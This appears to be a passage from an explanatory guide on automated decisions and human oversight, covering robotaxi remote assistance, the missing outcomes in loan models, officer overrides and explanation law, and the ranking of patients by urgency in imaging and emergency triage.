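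Companies should write the question as carefully as the software that sends it. For example, they could ask "What are the stop arms doing?" and offer the choices "out", "folded" and "I can't tell". This question covers only one thing, and an unsure agent can choose "I can't tell", which keeps the car waiting. Companies also need to be careful about what they reward. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and an agent under time pressure is more likely to answer from a first impression. Both points are inferred from a single incident with no published cause, so an operator should test alternative wordings on recorded scenes before relying on them.

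To plan for surges, an operator needs to know how many cars its staff can serve when all of them request help for the same reason. In the queue example, each car needs 30 seconds of an agent's time every three and a half minutes, so one agent can serve seven cars and 70 agents can serve 490. An operator with 1,000 cars on the road would have to take about half of them out of service, or reduce how often they request help, before a queue forms. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more agents or move work to another centre. Operators have to act early, as San Francisco showed, because a car already stuck at a junction is much harder to withdraw than one parked at a depot.

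Finally, some answers deserve a second check. When an agent is asked whether a vehicle is a school bus with active signals, a wrong "Yes" delays the passenger by a minute, while a wrong "No" can kill a child. A company could therefore send only the "No" answers to a second agent, which adds little work. Suppose agents wrongly answer "No" for one in 100 buses with active signals. If the two agents' mistakes were independent, both would be wrong for only one in 10,000 such buses. But if half of the errors come from a camera view that would mislead anyone, both will be wrong for about one in 200, and the second check only halves the risk. The second agent should therefore see a different camera angle or a later image, and should not see the first agent's answer.

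## What goes wrong when a model decides who gets a loan?

When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, it doesn't find out, because it sees repayment only on the loans it makes. This makes it hard for the lender to tell how good the model is, how good its loan officers are, and whether the officers improve on the model.

### From application to refusal

Suppose a woman asks an online lender for 10,000 dollars. The lender's software takes her income and job history from the form, fetches her credit record and passes everything to a model. Some models use only a few facts. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese small-business lender that gives its model over 20,000 variables, including records of what applicants buy.

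The model estimates an 11% chance that she will default. A cautious lender using the 10% threshold from the earlier example might automatically approve everyone below 8%, refuse everyone above 12%, and send the cases in between to a loan officer. The officer reads her payslips, perhaps phones her, and decides. If the officer refuses the loan, the lender sends her a notice, which in many countries must give reasons.

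Mistakes can happen at any of these steps. If someone types her income as 4,000 dollars instead of 40,000, the estimate may jump to 30%, and the lender will refuse her automatically before an officer can spot the error.

### The missing outcomes

Say 1,000 people apply. The lender approves 600 of them, and 30 of those default. Suppose also that 300 of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid.

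| | Would repay | Would default | Does the lender find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 approved | 570 | 30 | Yes |
| 400 refused | 300 | 100 | No |

The lender's records show that 95% of its approvals were right. Across all 1,000 applicants, however, only 670 decisions (67%) were right. The process refused 100 of the 130 people who would have defaulted, but also 300 of the 870 who would have repaid. The lender can calculate only the 95%, because it cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its records would look the same if all 400 of them would have defaulted, in which case 97% of its decisions were right, or if all 400 would have repaid, in which case 57% were.

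Some of the 300 refusals made business sense. At the earlier figures of 1,000 dollars earned on a repaid loan and 9,000 lost on a default, lending to all 400 applicants would have earned 300,000 dollars and lost 900,000. But the 400 may include a group that a better model could have identified as safe, and the lender can't look for that group because it has no repayment records for people it refused.

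Real lenders have larger gaps than this. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to LendingClub, a US online lender, from 2012. LendingClub made 53,367 loans, 8,644 of which ended in default. The other 86% of applications did not lead to a loan, so they have no repayment record. More than half of applicants had a credit score below 660 or no standard score. None of them got a loan, so a statistician cannot use similar borrowers to estimate how they would have repaid.

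*Reject inference* methods try to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) applies new checks to an earlier correction of this kind, made for a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. Of those accepted, 169 defaulted. From these numbers alone, the share of all applicants who would have defaulted could be anywhere from 1.7% to 61%. Narrowing that range requires assumptions, and the paper, whose author also worked on the earlier analysis, argues that the bank's data lack the information the correction needs. It also cites work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which such methods raised a model's accuracy over repeated retraining while its sensitivity collapsed.

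*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a credit model only on approved applicants systematically misstates how accurate and fair it is for everyone who applies. Retraining the model only on approved applicants can make matters worse. In a small mathematical example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out well. Each retraining pushes the model towards the most extreme version of its rule, because the training data never includes a case that could contradict that rule.

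### How refusals hide an officer's errors

The same gap keeps loan officers from discovering their mistakes. Suppose two officers each review 100 comparable borderline applications, and 10 applicants in each batch would default if given a loan.

| | Strict officer | Generous officer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 | 80 |
| Defaults among those approved | 2 (4%) | 4 (5%) |
| Profit | 30,000 dollars | 40,000 dollars |
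| Refused, but would have repaid (unseen) | 42 | 14 |

A bank that judges officers by their default rates would prefer the strict officer, who earned less and turned away three times as many good borrowers. Officers who know this have a reason to refuse loans when in doubt.

Comparing officers with a model is harder still, because officers may act on information that nobody recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this problem in general terms. In lending, an officer might approve applicants with weak credit records only after seeing a signed employment contract, and most of those approved might repay. An analyst who sees the weak records and the repayments, but not the contracts, could conclude that a model might safely approve everyone with a weak record.

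### Lending to a few refused applicants at random

A lender can get some of the missing information by approving a small random share of the people it would normally refuse. This costs least with applicants just beyond the cut-off. Suppose the model estimates a default risk between 10% and 15%, averaging 12.5%, for 100 of every 1,000 applicants, and the lender refuses them all. If it instead approves one in ten of them by lottery, it will have made 400 test loans after 40,000 applications.

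If the model's prediction is correct, 50 of these borrowers default and the test loses 100,000 dollars, or 250 dollars a loan. If their true default rate is 7%, about 28 default and the test earns 120,000 dollars. With 28 defaults, the plausible range for the true rate runs from about 5% to just under 10%, so the lender can be fairly confident that it has been refusing profitable customers. It would have missed more than a million dollars in profit from the 3,600 similar applicants who were not selected in the lottery. A test with only 20 loans would be nearly useless, since two defaults would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 32%.

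The lottery should include people whom officers refused, or it will reveal only the model's errors. Officers must not be able to cancel test loans, because they would probably cancel the ones that looked worst. Even a well-run test provides little information about applicants far below the cut-off. A test loan to someone with a 40% risk of default would lose 3,000 dollars on average, 12 times as much as one near the cut-off. The test can also harm borrowers. If the model is right, 50 people will end up with a default on their record because of a loan they would not otherwise have got.

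### Do overrides improve the decision?

For an early experiment in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen recruited 732 lay people online in 2019. Each person estimated the chance of default for each of 40 real LendingClub loans. The researchers scored every estimate as 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect estimate scored 1 and an answer of "50%" always scored 0.75.

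| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| The loan details only | 0.757 |
| The model's estimate as well | 0.802 |
| The model's estimate, after giving their own | 0.813 |
| The model's estimate, then how each loan turned out | 0.779 |
| *The model alone* | *0.823* |

Participants did better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone. Learning how each loan turned out made them less accurate. After the first result, many began to answer close to 0% or 100%, as though they had to guess the outcome instead of estimating its probability. Participants also could not tell how accurate they or the model had been.

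Participants did slightly better when they made their own estimate before seeing the model's, unlike in the heart-sound experiment. Part of the benefit seems to have come from practice, because their initial estimates improved sharply once they had seen the model's estimate for one loan. Green and Chen knew all the outcomes because they used only loans that LendingClub had granted, so the experiment cannot show how people would judge the applicants LendingClub refused.

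Professional loan officers don't necessarily make better decisions than a model. In a randomised experiment in car lending, automated decisions brought 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025, *Rise of the Machines*). People matched the machine on simple, low-risk loans but did much worse on risky and complicated ones, the cases lenders usually send to people.

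Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether people improve on a machine's output. They studied 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later and used a model to set each customer's credit limit. A random half received an on-screen slider for adjusting the model's score and limit. The suppliers with the slider had better results overall, but the improvement came only from customers that were private firms with neither public accounts nor social media pages. The slider made no detectable difference for other customers. When suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but also won more sales, so some apparent misjudgements may have been deliberate.

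Two experiments with Asian lenders were more favourable to people. In *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025), staff at a microloan company reduced defaults below the machine's own rate only when they had both extensive information about the applicant and an explanation of the machine's recommendation. *Better together* (W. P. Carey News, 2025) reports default rates of 10.6% for people using the extensive data, 5.2% for the machine and 3.1% for the two together with explanations. But default rates alone do not show how many good applicants each arrangement refused.

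*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) found that people and an algorithm together made better lending decisions than either did alone. Overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing approvals that ended in default, but frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often they overrode it, but helped them choose better which decisions to override. Overrides were most useful when the reasons contradicted each other or did not fit the case. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains from combining it with human judgment came from a small set of cases.

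Most of the laboratory studies of explanations found no such benefit, probably partly because these loan evaluators could check the algorithm's reasons against dozens of other facts about the applicant. But the two lending experiments share two researchers and a similar design, so other teams need to repeat them with other lenders.

At the Chinese small-business lender, loan officers spend about 30 minutes online with each applicant before accepting or changing the AI's recommendation. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers lent 27% more per loan than the AI recommended, charged less interest (14.5% instead of 18.2%) and gave borrowers longer to repay. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the AI. But the officers made about 43% of the loans less valuable.

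The average gain is less certain than it looks. The researchers could not observe the AI's profit, so they had to make assumptions, for instance that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's smaller, more expensive loans. Most of the difference came from lending larger amounts rather than choosing better borrowers. Because of Chinese privacy rules, the lender also keeps no data on refused applicants, so the researchers cannot identify good borrowers whom both the AI and the officer turned away.

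Loan officers added more value when they recorded information the AI could not easily get, such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when they asked for figures the AI had already processed, and when they worked at peak hours or around national holidays. In July 2024 the company began to count loan quality in officers' evaluations. Officers then made better use of what they learned in interviews, but the effects of fatigue and distrust of the AI grew worse.

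These studies support overrides mainly when the officer has relevant information that the model lacks. A lender could require officers to write down that information before changing a decision, so that it can later check which kinds of information predicted repayment.

### Whom overrides favour

Officers at the Chinese lender generally changed terms in the borrower's favour. Their changes added less value when the officer and borrower came from the same home town, which suggests that officers were lenient towards people they had something in common with. An applicant without such a connection may get a stricter decision, and a reviewer could not detect this from any single file.

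Human review can also leave the borrower worse off. LendingClub selected some borrowers at random for verification by staff. *Second Opinions* compares people with identical recorded credit profiles and finds that those who went through this review paid significantly higher interest. The reviewers' changes predicted default better than the model alone did, so the reviewers had apparently noticed real risks.

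Evidence on gender and race is mixed. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, the AI treated spending on online games as a sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men. People who saw both the AI's explanation and the extensive data reduced the bias. Green and Chen had no data on borrowers' race, but they ran a parallel experiment on bail decisions, in which a high risk score raised participants' estimates more for black defendants than for white ones.

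Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that recorded risk factors explained most of the racial gap in US mortgage refusals. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, at least partly because of risk factors missing from the researchers' data. This is evidence against widespread unequal treatment of otherwise similar applicants in recent years. It doesn't show whether the recorded factors are fair, since minority applicants had lower credit scores and more debt on average.

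In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over alleged faults in both its lending models and their human oversight. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the state alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to be penalised, that a fixed rule refused people because of their immigration status, and that staff made arbitrary assessments. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations* adds that underwriters allegedly overrode models without written policies, so similar applicants got different results. Earnest denied the allegations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025).

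### Reasons for a refusal

Refused applicants in the Earnest case also received letters that allegedly gave inaccurate reasons. In the United States, such a letter is called an *adverse action notice*. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally give a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender must state the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough. But the official commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short, so a lawful notice may give an applicant little idea of what to change.

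These duties apply whether a person or a model made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, addressed complex models in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The law firm Krieg DeVault sets out the position that a lender cannot excuse a breach by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) also lists a withdrawn circular on the proper use of the CFPB's sample refusal forms. The withdrawals removed the regulator's interpretation but left the Act and Regulation B in place.

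Even an honest lender has to choose how to identify the main reason for rejecting an applicant. Suppose a simple model gives 2 points for each 1,000 dollars of annual income and 5 points for each full year with the current employer, and approves applicants who score at least 110. An applicant with an income of 40,000 dollars and four years in her job scores 100 and is rejected. Compared with an approved borrower who has 50,000 dollars and five years, she scores 20 points lower on income and 5 lower on job tenure, so the main reason is income. Compared with one who has 42,000 dollars and ten years, she scores 4 points lower on income and 30 lower on tenure, so the main reason is tenure. A lender has to pick one method of comparison and keep to it, or it can justify almost any reason afterwards.

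### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have produced a different result. This applicant is 10 points short, so the lender could tell her that she would have been approved with an income of 45,000 dollars. It could also truthfully say that six years with her employer would have been enough, but she can only reach that by waiting two more years.

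The first suggestion may be less practical than it looks, because the quickest way for her to earn more may be to change jobs. That would reset her tenure to zero and lower her score to 90. The explanation treated income as something she could change without affecting her tenure. In a new job, she would need to earn 55,000 dollars.

Suppose her employer raises her salary to 45,000 dollars a few months later, before she completes a fifth year. Meanwhile, the lender has retrained the model, which now gives 1.8 points per 1,000 dollars instead of 2. The cut-off is still 110.

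| Her situation | Original score | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| When refused: 40,000 dollars, 4 years | 100 | 92 |
| Pay rise: 45,000 dollars, 4 years | 110 | 101 |
| New job: 45,000 dollars, 0 years | 90 | 81 |
| Larger pay rise: 50,000 dollars, 4 years | 120 | 110 |

She has done exactly what the letter described, and the lender refuses her again. The missing outcomes could even have caused the model to change. If officers approved low earners only when something unrecorded counted in their favour, the low earners in the new training data repaid unusually well, which made income look less important than it is.

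A lender could reduce this risk by quoting 50,000 dollars from the start, but that would discourage people who need less. It could instead honour the original suggestion for six months, much as some lenders hold a mortgage rate. That would keep the promise but expose the lender to some loans that are too risky by its newer model's estimate. At the least, it should keep a copy of the old model so it can check what it told her. Applicants may also raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, which is a reason for lenders not to disclose everything.

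An explanation of a loan refusal describes the model but doesn't show whether the refusal was right. It is probably most useful when it exposes a mistake in the data. An applicant who sees that the lender incorrectly recorded her income as 4,000 dollars can correct the figure straight away, without changing anything in her life.

### Contesting a decision in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a lender relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant must still be able to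 get a person to intervene, put her side of the case and contest the decision.

Lenders often buy scores from another company, which can make it unclear who made the decision. In one case, a bank refused an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that grants no loans. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore apply to the score even if someone at the bank nominally makes the final decision. The court gave no test for what counts as drawing strongly, so a lender would be wise to record how often its officers depart from the score and why.

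A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with explanations. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not meet this requirement. It suggested that explaining how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims its method is a trade secret has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

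Article 22 leaves a gap for decisions in which a person plays a real part but a model still does much of the work. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, due to apply from 20 November 2026, partly fills it. It covers credit assessments that merely *involve* automated processing of personal data, and entitles consumers to an explanation, a chance to respond and a human review. (The EU AI Act puts separate duties on credit-scoring systems.)

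The United Kingdom loosened its rules on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the UK version of Article 22. Lenders may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell applicants about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers.

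A reviewer who sees only the original score and file has little basis for a different decision and may repeat the first one. The interviews from China suggest that the reviewer should ask for facts the model never had, such as why last year's income fell. When an appeal succeeds, the lender also learns whether someone it first refused repays the loan. But these borrowers chose to appeal and persuaded a reviewer, so their repayment records cannot show whether everyone else the lender refused would have repaid.

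## What goes wrong when a model ranks patients by urgency?

A model that ranks patients by urgency only determines who waits, whereas a lender's model can lead to people being refused. Moving one patient forward makes others wait longer, and some may get worse in the meantime. Unlike a wrongly refused loan, ranking a patient too low often comes to light, because an untreated illness tends to progress, but by then treatment may be less effective.

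### Scans, alerts and advice

Hospitals and app makers use urgency models in three main ways.

| Use | What the model changes | Who can notice a missed patient |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering a queue of scans | Which image a radiologist opens first | Nobody, until a radiologist reaches the image |
| Alerting staff | Which patient gets extra attention now | A nurse or doctor who sees the patient anyway |
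| Advising patients | Whether and how soon someone seeks care | The patient, or someone at home |

When a model misses something on a scan and ranks the scan low, the radiologist opens it later, which delays the chance to notice the mistake. A nurse who gets no alert about a patient may still see that he is grey and sweating. But no clinician is watching when a chatbot tells someone with a dangerous headache to rest at home. That person never joins a queue, and no hospital has a record of the mistake.

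### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition, and that a tool detects it with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The tool flags 18 of the 20 and misses 2. It also flags 98 of the 980 patients without the condition, so only 18 of its 116 alerts, or about one in six, are correct.

If π is the share of patients who have the condition (the *base rate*), then

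share of alerts that are right = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

In the example, the share of alerts that are true is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or 15.5%. The rarer the condition, the more the false alerts outnumber the true ones.

| Patients with the condition, per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Missed | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 2 | 16% |
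| 50 | 45 | 95 | 5 | 32% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 50% |

The alerts are still informative. With 20 cases per 1,000, a patient's chance of having the condition is 2% before the tool runs, 16% after an alert and about 0.2% without one. The accuracy in the example is realistic. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports an average sensitivity of 92% and an average specificity of 91% for 12 tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for spotting a blocked artery in brain scans.

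If the hospital raised the threshold so that sensitivity was 70% and specificity was 98%, the tool would produce about 20 false alerts instead of 98 but would miss 6 patients instead of 2.

### Alarm fatigue

The stricter setting catches fewer urgent patients but may work better in practice because it causes less *alarm fatigue*. People who get many false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all. Suppose staff learn that five in six of the sensitive setting's alerts are false and start acting on only 60% of them. They would reach about 11 of the 18 urgent patients it flags. If they act on 95% of the stricter setting's alerts, they would reach about 13 of the 14 it flags. These response rates are invented, but a hospital could measure its own.

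*Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) reports interviews with 12 Stockholm doctors who regularly read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). All of them worked with software that prints an automatic interpretation on each ECG. Some trusted it to recognise a normal ECG, but others complained of false alarms. One doctor said he was irritated by warnings about changes he had already ruled out, and another chose not to use the interpretations at all. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are, and the software was a conventional system, not a newer machine learning one.

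Hospital wards have long used warning scores to find patients who are getting worse. NEWS2, the standard score for adults in England, is calculated from vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. It produces many false positives, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. Machine learning has reduced this problem but not solved it. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review by Linnen and colleagues in which staff had to assess 7.1 patients to find one who was deteriorating when they used traditional scores, and 4.9 when they used statistical or machine learning models. With the tool in the example above, staff would have to assess 6.4 patients.

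*Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* reports that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate seriously, and cites real-world deployments in which machine learning alerts were associated with lower mortality. This association is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, because a hospital that installs alerts may also add staff or change how its emergency team works.

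### The TRICORDER trial

Staff may stop using even an accurate tool, and not only because of false alarms. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomised 205 British general practices. Clinicians in 96 practices received stethoscopes that record 15 seconds of heart sound and electrical activity. Algorithms check the recordings for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease. The other 109 practices carried on as usual.

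After a year, practices with the stethoscopes had diagnosed heart failure no more often than the others (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). By then, 70% of the practices given stethoscopes had stopped using them or used them infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*. Kelshiker told Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, that the stethoscopes added steps to routine care and did not connect well with electronic health records.

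The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, or about one a month each. Their practices had 701,933 registered patients, so at most 1.8% of patients were examined with the device. Even if the device had more than doubled heart failure detection in these patients, and they had otherwise been typical, total diagnoses would have risen by only about 2%, which a trial with this much statistical uncertainty could not have detected.

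Patients examined with the stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis as similar patients in the control group, and 3.45 times as likely to receive one of atrial fibrillation. These figures are much weaker evidence than the randomised comparison because, under the TRICORDER protocol, clinicians chose whom to examine and may have picked patients whose hearts they were already worried about. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, adds that the researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to their records. Two-thirds of the people the stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it, as one would expect from a good test for an uncommon disease.

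The trial shows that handing out the device achieved little. It leaves open whether the device would help in practices where using it takes no extra effort.

### How a low rank delays the patients the model missed

Alerts add to staff's work, while reordering a queue only shifts waiting from some patients to others. Suppose radiologists start the day with one scan from each of the 1,000 patients in the example and read 100 an hour. In random order, the average wait is 5 hours. If they read the 116 flagged scans first, the 18 patients the tool caught wait about 35 minutes on average, and the 2 it missed wait about 5 hours and 35 minutes. The average over all 1,000 is still 5 hours because the radiologists read at the same rate.

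A ranking that saves 18 patients more than four hours each and delays two others by 35 minutes could delay those two for longer in a working hospital, where new scans arrive all day and newly flagged ones keep overtaking a scan that the model missed. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated this for about a million chest X-rays, using arrival and reporting times from a Hamburg hospital. The results for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the most urgent of the eight findings, were as follows.

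| Reading order | Average time to report | Longest time to report |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 min | 890 min |
| AI ranking | 36 min | 1,178 min |
| AI ranking, tuned to miss fewer cases | 37 min | 1,293 min |
| AI ranking with a ceiling on waiting time | 39 min | 979 min |

Ranking X-rays by urgency cut the average wait by more than half, but the longest wait grew by almost five hours. Tuning the AI to miss 5% of collapsed lungs instead of 18% did not shorten the longest wait, because the AI still missed some in a million X-rays and now put four times as many false positives ahead of them.

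The ceiling on waiting time worked better. Any X-ray that had waited too long moved to the front, however the AI had classified it. This added three minutes to the average wait and cut the longest wait by more than three hours, though the longest wait was still longer than when X-rays were read in order of arrival. The evidence comes only from a simulation based on one hospital, but the rule is easy to implement and does not depend on the AI being right.

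Patients can also lose out because the tool isn't designed to detect their condition. The FDA has cleared more than 87 AI triage devices for medical images, and most detect a single condition. Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA modelled a radiologist reading two kinds of urgent brain scan, some showing a blocked artery and others a bleed under the skull, with an AI that detects only the blocked arteries. In a moderately busy clinic, patients with a blocked artery gained most when the AI's false positive rate was about 20%. At that rate, patients with a bleed waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without the AI, and their extra wait grew to about 50 minutes as the false positive rate rose further.

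On average, a patient with a blocked artery always gained more time than a patient with a bleed lost. But in the model, there were almost four patients with a bleed for every one with a blocked artery, so comparing the averages understates the total delay. Adding another AI to detect bleeds would help those patients but delay people with other urgent conditions that have no AI.

### Trials of AI ranking in imaging

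Reordering scans has saved a lot of time where they used to wait for hours and a doctor could act on the result at once. *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU* describes an early deployment by Arbabshirani and colleagues, in which an AI moved 60 head scans with suspected bleeding from the routine queue to the urgent one. The median time to diagnosis fell from 512 minutes to 19. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* reports that, among patients with strokes caused by a blocked artery, those whose scans went through an AI detector started treatment 23 minutes sooner after reaching hospital than those with standard care.

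Ranking patients by urgency helps less where staff already work quickly. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) analysed 8,723 head scans and found no significant difference in how soon radiologists opened flagged and unflagged scans from the emergency department.

The largest randomised test so far found that a faster report does not necessarily lead to a faster diagnosis. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors in five English hospital trusts. Radiologists and reporting radiographers could see the AI's markings on every X-ray. On randomly chosen days, the AI also moved suspicious X-rays up the queue.

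| Median time from X-ray | Without reordering | With reordering |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

The 13 hours saved were lost waiting for a CT scanner and a clinic appointment, and the two-day difference in time to diagnosis could easily have been due to chance. The English guideline recommends a CT scan on the same day as the X-ray, but only 172 patients had one. In an earlier and much smaller study by members of the same team, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day. That cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32, probably because somebody had arranged the next step in advance. Because the AI's markings were visible on all days, the trial cannot show whether the AI helps people find more cancers.

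It does report many false positives. Experts reviewed most of the X-rays on which the AI and the human report disagreed about at least one finding. They upheld 1,306 of the AI's 7,089 flags for nodules (small round spots that may be cancer), or 18%, close to the share in the base-rate example. The people reading the X-rays told the researchers they could dismiss most false flags quickly. Quick dismissal has its own risk, because 150 of the flags the experts rejected were on X-rays of people who were later diagnosed with lung cancer, although the flagged spot may have been unrelated to the cancer.

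Cancers took longest to diagnose when both the AI and the reader had classified the X-ray as normal. The median time to diagnosis for these 33 cancers was 177 days, compared with 38 days when both had classified the X-ray as abnormal. The low rank did not necessarily cause the delay. A tumour that neither can detect is hard to diagnose wherever its X-ray is in the queue, and the researchers made this comparison afterwards, combining days with and without reordering.

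### Triage in the emergency department

A triage nurse meets every patient, including those the tool ranks low, so a nurse has a better chance than a radiologist with a long queue of noticing an urgent patient the tool has missed. Some evidence from real use suggests that nurses and the tool work well together. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses with an AI tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster.

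Most other research compares models with past decisions. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* gave seven language models the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital, where emergency physicians had assigned urgency levels in real time. The best models chose the same level as the physicians 61.7% of the time. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini read the notes of two children at a time and chose the more urgent case. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better when the children differed more in urgency.

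These figures are hard to interpret because people make mistakes too. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites evidence that even trained nurses may misclassify a substantial minority of patients. When a model disagrees with the physician, the model is sometimes right, and only the patient's outcome can show which of them was.

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI and remote triage. In four studies of adults, the pooled AUC was 0.874. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who becomes critically ill than to one who does not. It measures ranking, so it does not show how many alerts will be false at a given threshold. The review estimates that, per 10,000 visits, AI could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed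 critical cases and 45 to 120 more patients wrongly treated as urgent. These figures are modelled from assumed thresholds and base rates, and nobody has yet observed them in a hospital.

A tool's ranking can also reflect prejudices that the nurse is supposed to correct. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center paired real patients who looked equally ill on arrival, though only one in each pair later got worse. They asked AI models whom to see first, then changed a single detail in the record. Adding a stigmatising label moved some of the patients who later got worse down the queue. A nurse who reads the same record may share the bias, so human review is not an independent check here.

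One possible safeguard is to let a nurse raise a patient's urgency at any time but require a second clinician's agreement to lower it. In the base-rate example, suppose a nurse raises one of the two missed patients, along with 5% of the 882 unflagged patients who are not seriously ill. The department then sees 19 of the 20 seriously ill patients early instead of 18, but it also has 44 more false alarms. If the nurse could also lower urgency alone, and wrongly did so for one of the 18 correctly flagged patients, the department would again see only 18 early.

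There seems to be no trial of this rule. In the English chest X-ray trial, radiographers could flag worrying images themselves throughout, so the results do not show what difference the flagging made. The rule also adds to alarm fatigue because it makes urgency easier to raise than to lower. A hospital that adopts it needs someone available to approve reductions in urgency.

### Chatbots that advise patients

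Symptom checkers can help people choose care. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) reports that users of one such tool, studied by Cotte and colleagues, became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. General chatbots, which many more people use, have done worse in tests.

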